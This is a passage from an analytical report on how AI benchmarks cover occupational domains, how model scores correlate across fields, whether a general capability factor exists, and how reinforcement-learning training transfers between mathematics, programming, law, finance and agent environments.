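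Together, the benchmarks cover 13 of the 23 job families in the domain taxonomy (56.5%) and 35 of the 41 activities in the skill taxonomy (85.4%). Wang and colleagues attribute the gap to activities recurring across occupations, so a task from a single narrow job can involve several of them. A developer whose system did well on all 43 benchmarks could therefore claim that the system handled most kinds of work activity, even though ten job families were untested. Whether that matters depends on how much of a job remains beyond its general activities.

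Even 56.5% is a generous figure, because a job family counts as covered if a single task matches it. Legal work makes up only 0.3% of the 19,179 examples, or around 60. (The total is larger than the number of sampled tasks, probably because a task that matches two domains counts twice.) Wang and colleagues estimate that 70% of legal work is digital, so a need for physical labour doesn't explain why there are so few legal examples. Most of the benchmarking effort goes to computer and mathematical occupations, which employ 7.6% of American workers.

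A benchmark's size is also a poor guide to its breadth. WebShop, a benchmark about online shopping, has 12,251 tasks that span two job families, while GDPval's 220 tasks span eleven.

Of the example tasks Wang and colleagues mapped to domains, 77.1% matched more than one, though only 8.5% matched more than three. Suppose a system passes 100 benchmark tasks that each ask for a program to calculate the value of bonds. Crediting it with both software and finance would count the same successes twice, and those successes are little evidence that it can repair a web server or judge a company's management. Counting each domain separately requires some tasks that fall within that domain and outside the others.

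Percentages like these also depend on how finely a taxonomy divides the work. Wang and colleagues criticise benchmarks for concentrating on getting information and working with computers, which they say make up only 3.1% and 2.4% of employment when weighted by importance. Neither figure is low if 41 activities share the total, since an equal share would be 2.4%. Singulariki places getting information in the 99th percentile of activities by average importance. The criticism is stronger for interaction with other people, which most jobs require and the benchmarks largely omit.

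Using a language model made it possible to map thousands of tasks, but it limits what the results can show. Wang and colleagues checked 90 examples by hand and found that agreement between two human annotators and the model was 90.9% for domains and 89.3% for skills. With a sample that small, the true rates could be about six percentage points higher or lower. The check is even less informative about law, because if 0.3% of examples are legal, 90 random ones would most likely include none. A few dozen mislabelled tasks elsewhere in the data could double the legal share or reduce it to zero.

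Wang and colleagues also asked the model to list every relevant domain, so a loose interpretation of "relevant" would raise the 77.1%. The model saw only the instructions for each task, so its labels describe what the task appears to involve. An agent might do something quite different, such as writing a short program to answer a question about a contract.

Finally, Wang and colleagues stopped drawing tasks from a benchmark once new ones added little coverage, so they took 300 of WebShop's 12,251 tasks and all of GDPval's 220. Small benchmarks therefore have extra weight in the sample, and the legal share of all 72,342 tasks could differ from the share in the sample.

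### What a list of activities leaves out

A task needs two labels if we want to distinguish its field from the main capability it uses. The benchmark in *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) has 87 tasks in eight domains, including natural science, software engineering, and finance and economics. The paper mentions scientific signal processing, whose field is natural science and whose main capability is signal processing. A sound engineer might also use signal processing to restore an old recording. The two tasks would share a capability label but not a field label, because the scientist also has to know what a plausible measurement looks like.

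SkillsBench was designed to measure the value of this sort of knowledge. Each task comes with a package of written procedures and reference material for its type of problem, and the agent attempts the task both with the package and without it. (Li and colleagues call the packages "Skills", which is a different use of the word from the one here.) The packages may not contain the answer. These are the average pass rates over 18 combinations of a model and the software that runs it:

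| Domain | Tasks | Without the package | With the package | Share of failures removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural science | 14 | 42.0% | 70.8% | 50% |
| Software engineering | 16 | 37.6% | 49.2% | 19% |
| Finance and economics | 9 | 19.1% | 33.3% | 18% |

In natural science, half the failures disappeared when the agents received the right procedures. The agents could evidently already read files, run programs and analyse data well enough to do these tasks, but did not know how people in the field do them. Li and colleagues suggest that the packages help most where a model's training included little of the relevant procedure. The finance result is harder to interpret. Two thirds of attempts failed even with the package, so either the packages omitted something important or the difficulty was not mainly procedural. There were only nine finance tasks, so a few unusually hard ones could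 account for the low score.

O\*NET rates knowledge separately from work activities, so a measure of the distance between jobs that uses only activities ignores differences in knowledge. One of the 41 activities is evaluating information to determine whether something complies with "laws, regulations, or standards", which developers rate at 74. A developer does this when checking a program against its specification, and so does a lawyer when checking a merger against competition law. The two jobs could have identical ratings for this activity even if neither person could do the other's work. Demand profiles, which rate how much of each ability a task requires, are one attempt to describe work in more detail.

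The fields also differ in what counts as good enough. A program that passes its tests may be fit for use even if nobody can prove it correct. A criminal conviction requires proof beyond reasonable doubt, while most civil claims need only be more likely than not. A scientist may need enough data to rule out chance, but an investment analyst often has to make a recommendation before all the evidence is available. Learning when to stop checking code therefore doesn't by itself teach an agent how much checking a legal opinion needs.

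The fields also differ in who finds mistakes and how soon. A programmer can often run the code and see it fail within seconds, while a lawyer's mistake may stay hidden until an opponent with a strong interest in finding it reads the contract years later. O\*NET covers some of this under "work context", which includes a survey question about how serious an uncorrectable mistake would be. Among developers, 30% answered "fairly serious" and 13% "not serious at all". A distance calculated from work activities doesn't include these answers.

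Benchmarks tend to hide this difference. Wang and colleagues think benchmark developers favour fields where tasks are easy to specify and results are easy to verify. SkillsBench accepts only tasks that a program can mark as passed or failed, in finance as well as in software. This makes the scoring consistent, but it excludes work such as judging whether a company is a sound investment, where the outcome may not be known for years and even a good analysis can turn out wrong. A system that does well on both sets of tasks has shown it can do checkable work in two fields, which is narrower than competence in software and finance.

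## Do AI systems that are good in one field tend to be good in others?

Another way to compare fields is to check whether the same AI systems do well in them. On the benchmarks researchers have studied, a system that scores well in one field usually scores well in others, partly because newer systems are better at almost everything. There is still little evidence about legal and financial work.

### What a correlation shows

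Suppose ten AI systems take a programming test and a contract-review test. If the two fields were completely separate, a system's rank on one test would not help predict its rank on the other. If the systems ranked in almost the same order on both, that would be a reason to treat the fields as one domain, at least when comparing systems.

A correlation measures how closely two sets of scores follow each other. It is 1 if they rise together in a straight line, 0 if there is no straight-line trend, and −1 if one falls in a straight line as the other rises. A rank correlation uses each system's place in the order instead of its score, so it doesn't matter if the scores on one test bunch together near the top.

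Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, sorted 15 benchmarks into mathematics, coding, reasoning and "other", and reported the rank correlations among them in *Benchmark scores are well correlated*. The median correlation was 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories. Squaring these correlations gives the share of the variation in one ranking that the other accounts for, which is 62% within a category and 46% across categories. A coding score is therefore a fairly good guide to a mathematics score, though somewhat worse than another mathematics score would be.

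Some of these correlations come from very few models. Epoch AI required each pair of benchmarks to have only five models in common. With five models, two unrelated benchmarks would have a rank correlation of 0.7 or more about 12% of the time. The models with scores on both benchmarks may also be unusual.

Epoch also warns that the range of models' release dates affects how closely benchmarks agree. The time-horizon measure from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, covers models from 2019 to 2025, and models released that far apart will rank in the same order on almost any test. Fiction.liveBench covers only models released since December 2024, so its rankings could more easily differ from those of other benchmarks. Epoch's categories don't include law or finance.

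### From many correlations to one general factor

Fifteen benchmarks have 105 pairwise correlations, so researchers usually summarise them using methods from psychology. In 1904, Charles Spearman observed that people's scores on different mental tests all correlate positively, and proposed that a single general intelligence explains this pattern (Krakauer, 2026, *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*). A general factor is one statistical dimension that accounts for much of the variation in scores across many tests. Finding one does not show that a single ability causes the scores.

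Principal component analysis is a common way to look for such a dimension. It starts by putting all the benchmarks on the same scale, and then finds the weighted sum of scores on which the systems differ most. This sum is the first component. The next component is the weighted sum that captures most of the remaining differences while being uncorrelated with the first, and so on. With $K$ benchmarks there are $K$ components, and $\lambda_k$ is the amount of variation in component $k$. Krakauer uses two summaries:

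$$\rho_1 = \frac{\lambda_1}{\sum_k \lambda_k}, \qquad d_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_k \lambda_k\right)^2}{\sum_k \lambda_k^2}.$$

The share of variance, $\rho_1$, is the fraction of the total variance that the first component captures. The effective number of dimensions, $d_{\text{eff}}$, is 1 if a single component captures all of the variance and $K$ if all $K$ components capture equal amounts.

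If two benchmarks have a zero or positive correlation $r$, their principal components have sizes $1 + r$ and $1 - r$. When $r$ is 0, the first component has 50% of the variance and there are two effective dimensions. When $r$ is 0.8, the first component has 90% and the effective number of dimensions is about 1.2. With $K$ benchmarks, the first component's share is always at least $1/K$, so 50% is the minimum for two benchmarks but would be very high for forty.

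Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* applies this analysis to 39 benchmarks, after leaving out older ones and models with fewer than eight scores. The first component accounts for about half the variance. The benchmarks with the largest weights in it, including tests of science, programming and mathematics, all have positive weights of similar size, so a model that does well on one tends to do well on the rest.

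The second component is barely larger than expected from random data. Models score high on it if they are good at agentic tasks, such as operating a computer, but comparatively bad at vision and very hard mathematics. The top five models were all versions of Anthropic's Claude and the bottom five were all from OpenAI, so Epoch calls the component "Claudiness".

Epoch filled in the many missing scores using the five most similar models. This is a reasonable way to keep more of the data, but it may make the scores look more one-dimensional than they are, because it assumes that models with similar scores on some benchmarks have similar scores on others.

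### One number for each model

Because one component captures so much, Epoch gives each model a single number, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* sets out the basic formula for the score that model $m$ should get on benchmark $b$:

$$\text{predicted score}(m,b) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha_b (C_m - D_b)}}.$$

$C_m$ is the model's capability, $D_b$ is the benchmark's difficulty, and $\alpha_b$ controls how quickly scores rise with capability. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it. The units are arbitrary, and Epoch sets them so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet has a capability of 130 and GPT-5 has 150.

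The formula has no term for the field a benchmark belongs to. If it predicts scores well, a model's general capability is enough to estimate how it will do on programming or mathematics. Epoch AI cautions that a highly specialised model may get a low index even if it is very capable in its own field.

To look for such differences, Epoch also estimates $C_m$ from only the software or only the mathematics benchmarks. A model with a general index of 155 and a mathematics index of 160 does as well in mathematics as expected of a model with a general index of 160. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) found that most generations of Claude had a software index above their general index and a mathematics index below it, though the mathematics indexes of Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 were within one point of their general indexes. These indexes can't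 show whether AI is improving faster in one field than another, because Epoch rescales them all to grow at the same overall pace.

### The effect of release dates

A high correlation can appear even when there is a trade-off between two fields. In this invented example, a newer generation is better at both coding and law, but within each generation the better coder is the worse lawyer:

| Generation | Model | Coding score | Law score |
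|---|---|---|---|
| Oldest | A | 10 | 20 |
| Oldest | B | 20 | 10 |
| Middle | C | 50 | 60 |
| Middle | D | 60 | 50 |
| Newest | E | 80 | 90 |
| Newest | F | 90 | 80 |

Across all six models, the correlation is about 0.94 and the first component holds 97% of the variance. Within each generation the correlation is −1. (Two models always give 1 or −1 unless they tie, but subtracting each generation's average and then combining all six models also gives −1.)

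The 0.94 figure doesn't help someone choose between models E and F, because the one that is better at coding is worse at law. It does give some evidence about whether the next generation will improve in law as well as coding. Both figures are correct, but a claim that two fields are one domain requires that, among models of about the same age, those that are better at one are also better at the other.

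Krakauer took the scores of 19 models on five benchmarks and adjusted them for release date. The benchmarks were MMLU (general knowledge), GSM8K (school arithmetic), MATH (competition mathematics), HumanEval (short programs) and GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science). A linear trend in release date accounts for 47% to 72% of the variation in scores, depending on the benchmark. After Krakauer removed this trend, the first component's share of the variation fell from 90% to 77%, and all ten correlations between benchmarks stayed positive. Models that scored high for their release date on one benchmark usually did so on the others too, so release date explains only part of the pattern.

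Model size causes a similar problem. Companies often release large and small models at the same time, and the large one is usually better at most things. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2026) found that the dominant factor in scores from a public leaderboard seemed to be largely a proxy for size. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) reports that adjusting for size in Kearns' data lowers the average correlation from 0.64 to 0.48.

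Adjusting scores for a model's age or size can also remove too much. Newer and larger models may have more general ability, and the adjustment would subtract that too. Adjusted scores are best for comparing similar models, and unadjusted ones for describing how the whole field has advanced.

### Has the general factor weakened?

Krakauer also analysed four benchmarks (MMLU, GSM8K, MATH and HumanEval) separately for models from four periods:

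| Period | Models | Average correlation | First component's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 0.72 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 0.90 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 0.73 | 80% |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 0.43 | 64% |

Krakauer argues that the figure fell from 92% to 64% because developers, who had all been building larger models and training them on more data, began to specialise. Some, for example, built models that reason at length before answering, which helps more with competition mathematics than with recalling facts.

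The 64% comes from only four models, and one unusual model could easily produce a figure like that. Krakauer acknowledges that four models are too few for the standard test of whether a second component is real, and in the seven analyses with enough data, no second component passed that test. The comparison on all five benchmarks is a little stronger because it has seven models in each of the two middle periods, and the share falls from 92% to 77%.

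Even a real fall in the share might not mean that developers had specialised. As models approach full marks on a benchmark, the differences between their scores shrink, and luck and scoring errors account for more of the differences that remain. This lowers the correlations between benchmarks even if the underlying abilities are as closely related as before.

Krakauer's evidence for trade-offs between abilities is weaker than it looks. After removing the first component from the five-benchmark data, Krakauer found that seven of the ten correlations among the remainders were negative, with an average of −0.24, and concluded that knowledge trades off against code. But the component weights all five benchmarks almost equally, so each model's remainders must add up to about zero, and a model with a positive remainder on one benchmark must have a negative remainder on another. If the remainders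 vary by the same amount on every benchmark, this arithmetic alone makes the average correlation −0.25.

The positive correlations among the remainders are more informative. MATH, which tests hard mathematics, correlates with GPQA Diamond, which tests hard science (0.59). GSM8K, which tests easy arithmetic, correlates with HumanEval, which tests short programs (0.53). With only 19 models, this is just a hint that the benchmarks group by difficulty rather than by subject, since grouping by subject would have put MATH and GSM8K together.

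### Six structures for 4,000 models

Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *AI Cartography*, had far more data: the answers of over 4,000 openly available models to individual questions from six benchmarks. They compared six hypotheses about how the answers are related, and preferred one called the bifactor model. In this model, the chance that AI system $i$ answers question $j$ correctly depends on a general ability $g_i$ and on a separate ability $s_{ik}$ that matters only for benchmark $k$, the one that the question comes from:

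$$P(\text{correct}) = \sigma\left(a_j\, g_i + c_j\, s_{ik} - b_j\right).$$

Here $b_j$ is the question's difficulty, $a_j$ and $c_j$ measure how much each ability helps with it, and $\sigma$ turns the total into a probability between 0 and 1. The general and specific abilities are uncorrelated with one another, so two systems with the same general ability can differ on a test of following instructions if only one was trained for it.

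Hardy and colleagues checked how well each structure predicted answers they had held back. In the table, "discrimination" is the chance that a structure gives a higher prediction to a randomly chosen right answer than to a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. "Misfit" is how badly the structure reproduces the correlations between questions.

| Structure | Discrimination | Average error | Misfit |
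|---|---|---|---|
| Independent factors: a separate, unrelated ability for each benchmark | 0.95 | 0.22 | 0.09 |
| One general factor and nothing else | 0.90 | 0.23 | 0.06 |
| Hierarchical: a general ability that acts through the benchmark abilities | 0.94 | 0.24 | 0.05 |
| Correlated factors: distinct but related benchmark abilities | 0.73 | 0.35 | 0.05 |
| Bifactor | 0.95 | 0.21 | 0.05 |
| Correlated bifactor: the same, but the specific abilities may be related | 0.77 | 0.32 | 0.04 |

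The bifactor model predicts only slightly better than independent factors, with an average error of 0.21 instead of 0.22 and the same discrimination. The difference is probably small because of what the prediction test measures, not because the benchmarks have almost nothing in common. If a statistical model can already estimate a system's ability on one benchmark from its other answers there, a separate estimate of general ability adds very little.

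Misfit is a better guide to whether the benchmarks are related, and independent factors fit worst, with a misfit of 0.09 compared with 0.05 for the bifactor model. Hardy and colleagues reject the assumption that the benchmarks are independent, and found that even the more flexible structures underestimate how closely the benchmarks are related. Some structures also fitted well after they shuffled which questions belonged to which benchmark, so the benchmark labels describe only part of what groups of questions have in common.

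Each of the six categories is a benchmark, such as a test of instruction-following, competition mathematics or reasoning through long stories. One of them, MMLU-Pro, covers many subjects at once, but none tests software engineering or legal work. The results support a general factor plus something specific to each benchmark, but they can't show whether law requires its own specific ability.

### Legal, banking and professional tasks

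In *LLM Benchmarking via Representation Multi-task Learning*, Xie, Xu and colleagues (2026) analysed the answers of 4,272 models to MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exams, in 56 subjects including professional law. The correlations between subjects range from 0.49 to 0.99, with a median of 0.92, so models that do well on the law exam probably do well on most of the others.

This is limited evidence, partly because all the subjects use the same multiple-choice format, so any skill at choosing between four options raises every score. About 98% of the 4,272 models are versions that members of the public made by modifying a fairly small number of original models, so they provide much less independent evidence than 4,272 separately developed models would. A model could also pass a law exam and still be bad at drafting a contract.

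Zhu's study, from August 2026, is closer to professional work. It uses a leaderboard from the company Artificial Analysis with twelve benchmarks, four of which Zhu calls economic because they stand in for paid work or for tasks that require several steps with software tools:

- GDPval, which has people's jobs as its source of tasks
- Terminal-Bench v2.1, which consists of tasks on a computer's command line
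- τ³-Banking, in which a system has to follow a bank's policies, using a large set of documents, to make changes for a simulated customer
- τ²-Bench, which also tests the use of tools in conversations with simulated customers

Only 96 configurations had scores on all twelve benchmarks. (A configuration is a model with a particular setting for how much it reasons, so one model can appear several times.)

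Every pair of benchmarks correlated positively, with an average rank correlation of 0.79. Zhu used factor analysis, which, unlike principal component analysis, sets aside the variation unique to each benchmark. In a three-factor version, the first factor accounted for 74.5% of the shared variation. Adjusting for release date lowered this to 59.6%, but with so few models, the data are also compatible with no fall.

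The economic benchmarks did not form a separate factor under the rule Zhu had fixed in advance, either before or after the adjustment. When a more exploratory analysis forced the date-adjusted scores into three factors, the four economic benchmarks grouped with another set of command-line tasks, and scientific coding grouped with graduate-level science questions. If this holds up, the main division may be between carrying out long tasks and answering hard questions, which would put some kinds of programming closer to banking than to scientific programming. However, the three factors are strongly correlated and the estimates are imprecise.

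Zhu also tried to predict each economic score from the other eleven benchmarks. A simple average of the eleven accounted for 77% of the variation, and three factors accounted for 81%. With a different family of prediction methods, the three factors did worse than the average. A model's average score on the other benchmarks is therefore a good guide to its score on these tasks, and a more detailed profile adds little. However, the eleven benchmarks always included the other three economic ones, so Zhu did not test whether academic benchmarks alone can predict performance on professional work.

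*Economic Evaluations of Language Models* (2026) tests whether a benchmark for a particular occupation predicts performance in that occupation better than a general benchmark does. Its occupational benchmarks had an average rank correlation of 0.67 with GDPval scores for the same occupations. They did as well as or better than general benchmarks in most comparisons, though not all the results are statistically significant. If general ability were all that mattered, a benchmark made for one occupation should have no advantage. The results suggest that it may have a small one, but according to Zhu, they come from only ten models.

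Some correlations between professions exist because of how someone calculates the scores. Artificial Analysis' *Capability Indexes Methodology* describes separate indexes for law and for finance and accounting, which are weighted averages of several capabilities:

| Capability | Weight in the legal index | Weight in the finance index |
|---|---|---|
| Legal knowledge | 30% | none |
| Business knowledge | none | 25% |
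| Multi-step office work | 25% | 30% |
| Reasoning | 15% | 15% |
| Avoiding fabrication | 15% | 15% |
| Long documents | 10% | 5% |
| Using business software | 5% | 10% |

If both indexes used the same scores for everything except knowledge, they would have a correlation of 0.62 even if all seven capabilities were unrelated and varied equally between models. A high correlation between the indexes would therefore be poor evidence that models competent in law tend to be competent in finance, because much of it would come from counting the same results in both. The shared weights may still be sensible, since lawyers and accountants both handle long documents.

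### Deep and contingent explanations

Epoch contrasts two explanations for why one dimension captures so much. The "deep" explanation is that a single underlying ability determines how well a model does on tasks that seem unrelated, so improving it improves performance on all of them. The "contingent" explanation is that the abilities are separate and each needs its own work, but developers improve them together because customers want models that can do many things.

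AI systems that are good at one task are sometimes good at others, but not always. DeepMind's AlphaGo was better than any person at the board game Go but could do nothing else. By contrast, early language models improved at many language tasks at once through training on ordinary web text, and overtook systems built for each task.

If the deep explanation is right, high scores in programming and law are a good reason to expect competence in untested fields. If the contingent explanation is right, a claim that a system covers a long list of fields could be true even if skills hardly transfer between them.

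Epoch points out that both explanations predict that new models will be better across the board, so benchmark scores would look much the same under either. Claude's profile slightly favours the contingent explanation, because Anthropic concentrated on programming and agentic tasks and its models did not become equally strong in mathematics. Hardy and colleagues' results also favour it. Models trained to follow instructions scored much higher on the ability specific to the instruction-following benchmark, without a similar gain on the others.

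Neither finding is strong evidence. A deep general ability could exist alongside smaller specific ones, as in the bifactor model. Epoch gives more weight to developers' spending on training data for particular industries, but notes that this training might still generalise well. Epoch still treats the cause of the correlations as unknown in *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (August 2026). Training a model in one field and testing it in another is a more direct way to find out.

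### Abilities that every model has or lacks

The ADeLe Team, who rate tasks by how much of each ability they demand, object that factor analysis can only find abilities that differ between the systems in the sample. If every model can read English, reading English will not appear as a factor, even though almost every task depends on it. If no model can judge whether a witness is lying, that ability will not appear either. The number of factors therefore depends on which models and benchmarks a researcher includes, and the ADeLe Team note that different studies have found one, two and three factors.

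A general factor is an unreliable basis for inferring that a system will be competent in an untested field. The field may require an ability that every current model lacks. The models would then all fail, and the existing correlations would not have predicted it. For the same reason, finding one factor does not show that law and programming require the same abilities. They could require quite different ones that today's models all have.

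The objection matters less if the question is only whether models that are better in one field are also better in another. Abilities that all the models share are irrelevant to that question, and a correlation measures the right thing if the sample and benchmarks are suitable.

Models can have only one to three underlying abilities and still perform unevenly, though the ADeLe Team think these claims are inconsistent. If three models score 70, 80 and 90 in law and 10, 20 and 30 in plumbing, the correlation is 1 and a single factor captures all the variation between models, but every model is far better at law. The factor describes how the models differ from one another, not how each model's performance varies across tasks. In Epoch's formula, a field that is hard for all models has a higher difficulty.

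Adding different kinds of test-takers can reveal abilities that didn't show up before. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026) puts groups of people on the same scale as AI models. Most people get nearly full marks on certain visual and abstract puzzles and do little better than guessing on graduate-level science questions, while many models do the opposite. A single score can't rank people and models correctly on both kinds of test, so the analysis uses four abilities.

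The details of that analysis are uncertain. Only 6% of the possible scores were available, and the calculation needed extra assumptions to produce consistent abilities. Even then, four of its ten runs placed the groups of people differently. But the contrast between people and models is visible in the raw scores. Something similar could happen among AI systems alone. If one developer's models learned to do legal work that all the others failed at, law could begin to separate from the general factor even though the work itself had not changed.

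## Does training an AI system in one field improve it in another?

Training an AI system in one field sometimes improves it in another, but in many experiments it has no effect there or makes the system worse. The outcome depends on the two fields, which one the system trains in, and the starting model. Most of the evidence concerns mathematics and programming. Few experiments include a legal or financial test, and those that do mostly use small models.

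### What an experiment adds to a correlation

To test whether learning to program makes a model better at law, researchers can copy the model, train one of the copies on programming, and give both the same law test. The copies differ only in that training, so it caused any difference in their law scores that is too large to be chance. A correlation between programming and law scores across models can't establish this, because developers may have trained the models on both.

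A gain of three points on the law test is hard to judge without knowing what training on law would have achieved. The transfer ratio makes that comparison. It is the gain in field B after training on field A, divided by the gain in B after the same amount of training on B:

$$T_{A \to B} = \frac{S_B(\text{after } A) - S_B(\text{start})}{S_B(\text{after } B) - S_B(\text{start})},$$

where $S_B$ is the score on a test of field B. A ratio of 1 means that training on A helps with B as much as training on B does. A ratio of 0 means that it doesn't help, and a negative ratio usually means that it does harm. Singley and Anderson's formula for text editors has the same form, with seconds saved instead of points gained.

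The figures for an example come from Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking Barriers*. They started from a small open model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, and used RL to train one copy on 40,000 mathematics problems and another on 40,000 programming problems, with the same settings. GSM8K tests school arithmetic and MBPP tests short programs:

| | GSM8K | MBPP |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 74.7% | 47.4% |
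| After training on mathematics | 78.9% | 51.4% |
| After training on programming | 70.0% | 54.0% |

Training on mathematics raised the programming score by 4.0 points, while training on programming raised it by 6.6, so the transfer ratio from mathematics to programming is 4.0/6.6, or 0.61. In the other direction, training on programming lowered the arithmetic score by 4.7 points, while training on mathematics raised it by 4.2, which gives a ratio of −1.1. The transfer ratio therefore depends on direction, unlike the distance between two occupations' task profiles. A claim that two fields form one domain because skills transfer between them needs to specify the direction of transfer.

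The ratio also varies with the test, and it means little without the gains used to calculate it. On three harder mathematics tests, the same two copies give ratios from programming to mathematics of 0.43 (AIME 2024), 0.17 (MATH-500) and −3.4 (AMC 2023). The AMC 2023 ratio is so far below zero only because training on mathematics raised that score by just half a point. On HumanEval, another test of short programs, training on programming lowered the score from 65.2% to 53.0%, so there is no direct gain to use as a baseline.

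"The same amount of training" is ambiguous too. A model may learn more from forty thousand hard problems than from forty thousand easy ones, and the effect on other fields can change as training goes on. When Hu and colleagues trained on mathematics, the average gain on mathematics tests grew from 1.7 points after 100 steps to 4.7 after 1,200, while the average loss on other tests grew from 0.3 to 1.5.

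### Which fields gain from training elsewhere

Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, compared six fields: mathematics, programming, science, logic puzzles, questions about tables, and "simulation" (working out a program's output or input without running it). They trained separate copies of Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), each on 3,000 problems from a single field. They repeated this with a 32-billion-parameter version.

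Training in other fields readily raised scores in mathematics, programming and science, but scores in logic, simulation and tables rose little unless the model had trained on that field. Training a model to write programs did little to help it predict what programs do, much as practice writing LISP did not help people interpret it.

Cheng, Hao and colleagues suggest that the difference comes from the model's initial training. The model learned from text with a lot of mathematics, code and science, so practice in almost any field may bring out skills it already has in those subjects, whereas it may have seen too few logic grids to solve them without learning how. This is plausible, but they did not measure how much of each field the text contained. Difficulty is a partly competing explanation, because even within mathematics and programming, training in other fields raised scores much less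 on harder tests than on easier ones.

The difficulty of the training problems also matters. In a separate comparison, Cheng, Hao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on either an unfiltered set of mathematics problems or a harder selection. The harder set gave better results in mathematics, with a score of 21.7% on AIME 2024 instead of 15.8%, but worse results in programming, with a score of 73.1% on HumanEval instead of 82.3%. The effect on programming therefore varied with the choice of problems, even though both runs count as training on mathematics.

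Programming may also be too broad to treat as a single domain when measuring transfer. In *Can One Domain Help Others?*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B on either 10,000 mathematics problems or 12,000 programming problems. On HumanEval, a programming benchmark, mathematics training raised the score from 70.1% to 82.0% and programming training raised it to 80.5%, so the ratio of the mathematics gain to the programming gain is 1.15. On MBPP, another programming benchmark, mathematics training cut the score from 64.8% to 39.2% while programming training raised it to 67.4%, a ratio of −9.8.

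Both tests involve writing short programs, but the MBPP prompts included three worked examples and the HumanEval prompts had none. The mathematics training may therefore have changed how the model responds to a prompt more than how well it programs. Li, Pan and colleagues found that changing only the prompt template between training and testing could severely lower scores.

### Structured fields, law and finance

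Hu and colleagues attribute their results to the kind of reasoning each field needs. They call mathematics and programming structured, because solutions follow definite logical steps, and contrast them with "knowledge-intensive" fields such as law, finance and medicine. Besides their own training runs, they compared 18 publicly released models with the versions those models started from. On average, models trained only on mathematics gained 2.2 points on mathematics tests and 4.8 on programming tests. Models trained only on programming gained 9.5 on programming and 15.4 on mathematics. Models trained on either or both lost 0.3 points on the knowledge-intensive tests.

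A few extreme cases account for much of the gain from training on programming. One starting model built for programming solved 0.5% of MBPP problems before RL and 76.8% afterwards. Because these problems are simple, the model probably failed at first because it wasn't giving its answers in the form that the test expects. Its arithmetic score rose from 11.4% to 80.1%, perhaps also because it learned to give answers in the expected form.

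To check whether mathematics and programming are alike, Hu and colleagues had one language model solve sample problems and another label each step, for example as planning, carrying out a step or checking. They compared the mix of labels between fields using the Jeffreys divergence, which is 0 for identical mixes. It was 0.18 between mathematics and programming, 0.29 between mathematics and the knowledge-intensive fields, and 0.69 between programming and those fields. These values fit the average pattern of transfer. But the divergence, like a distance between jobs, is the same in both directions, so it can't explain why mathematics helped programming more than programming helped mathematics.

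The evidence on law and finance is thinner than the word "knowledge-intensive" suggests. Hu and colleagues used one legal test, LegalBench, and one financial test, FinBench. These are the scores from their own training runs, where the last row is a copy trained on 40,000 problems from many subjects other than mathematics and programming:

| | LegalBench | FinBench |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 58.6% | 52.0% |
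| After mathematics | 58.5% | 44.7% |
| After programming | 59.1% | 47.2% |
| After other subjects | 58.4% | 41.4% |

The financial score fell in every run, and it fell most after the training that was supposed to be closest to finance. The legal score hardly changed in any run. No copy of the model was trained on law alone or finance alone, so it is impossible to calculate a transfer ratio into either field.

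The released model DeepCoder-1.5B-Preview started from the same model as Hu and colleagues' copies and was also trained only on programming, but its scores rose on both tests, to 61.7% in law and 58.0% in finance. Whether training on programming helps with finance seems to depend on which programming problems are used and how the training is set up.

Two of the released models were trained on finance. Fino1-8B dropped from 61.1% to 28.7% on LegalBench and from 31.6% to 27.7% on FinBench, while Fin-o1-14B lost about four points on each test. Since the training didn't improve either model's finance score, the LegalBench drops tell us little about how successful finance training would affect legal skill.

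The six-field study adds only a little evidence on these professions. It had no legal test, and its developers removed finance questions from the science data. Its closest material to finance was two sets of questions about tables, MultiHiertt, which draws on financial reports, and FinQA, which is about financial tables. The transfer experiment used MultiHiertt for both training and testing, and counted its scores towards the tables field, which gained little from training in other fields. FinQA appeared only in a later comparison of finished models. In that comparison, the 7-billion-parameter model trained on all six fields scored 44.9% on MultiHiertt, and a model trained mainly on mathematics scored 38.1%. On FinQA, the six-field model scored 34.7% and the mathematics model 37.6%. The six-field model was trained on MultiHiertt questions but not on FinQA ones. The two models differed in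 other ways too, so this only hints that training on one set of financial tables may not help with another.

### Agents trained in one environment

Professional work often takes many steps, but most of these tests require a single answer. *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?* (2026) notes that researchers mostly test RL-trained agents in settings similar to those used in training, so whether the training transfers to new environments remains an open question.

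Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, tested it with four simulations that an agent operates through text. In WebShop it looks for a product that matches a request, in Sokoban it pushes a box to a target without getting stuck, in ALFWorld it does household tasks, and in SciWorld it does similar tasks in a laboratory with more specialised tools. They trained copies of a model based on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in one simulation each and measured the share of tasks completed in all four:

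| Trained in | WebShop | Sokoban | ALFWorld | SciWorld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 38.3% | 14.1% | 21.9% | 18.0% |
| WebShop | 67.0% | 9.0% | 17.0% | 13.8% |
| Sokoban | 34.0% | 49.8% | 20.0% | 13.0% |
| ALFWorld | 30.5% | 9.8% | 82.5% | 10.0% |
| SciWorld | 35.8% | 12.0% | 19.8% | 38.2% |

Every copy improved greatly in its own simulation and got worse in the other three. The ratio from ALFWorld (household tasks) to SciWorld (laboratory tasks) is −8.0/20.2, or −0.40, and from SciWorld to ALFWorld it is −2.1/60.6, or −0.03. The household and laboratory simulations look the most alike from their descriptions, yet household training reduced laboratory performance more than shopping or box-pushing training did.

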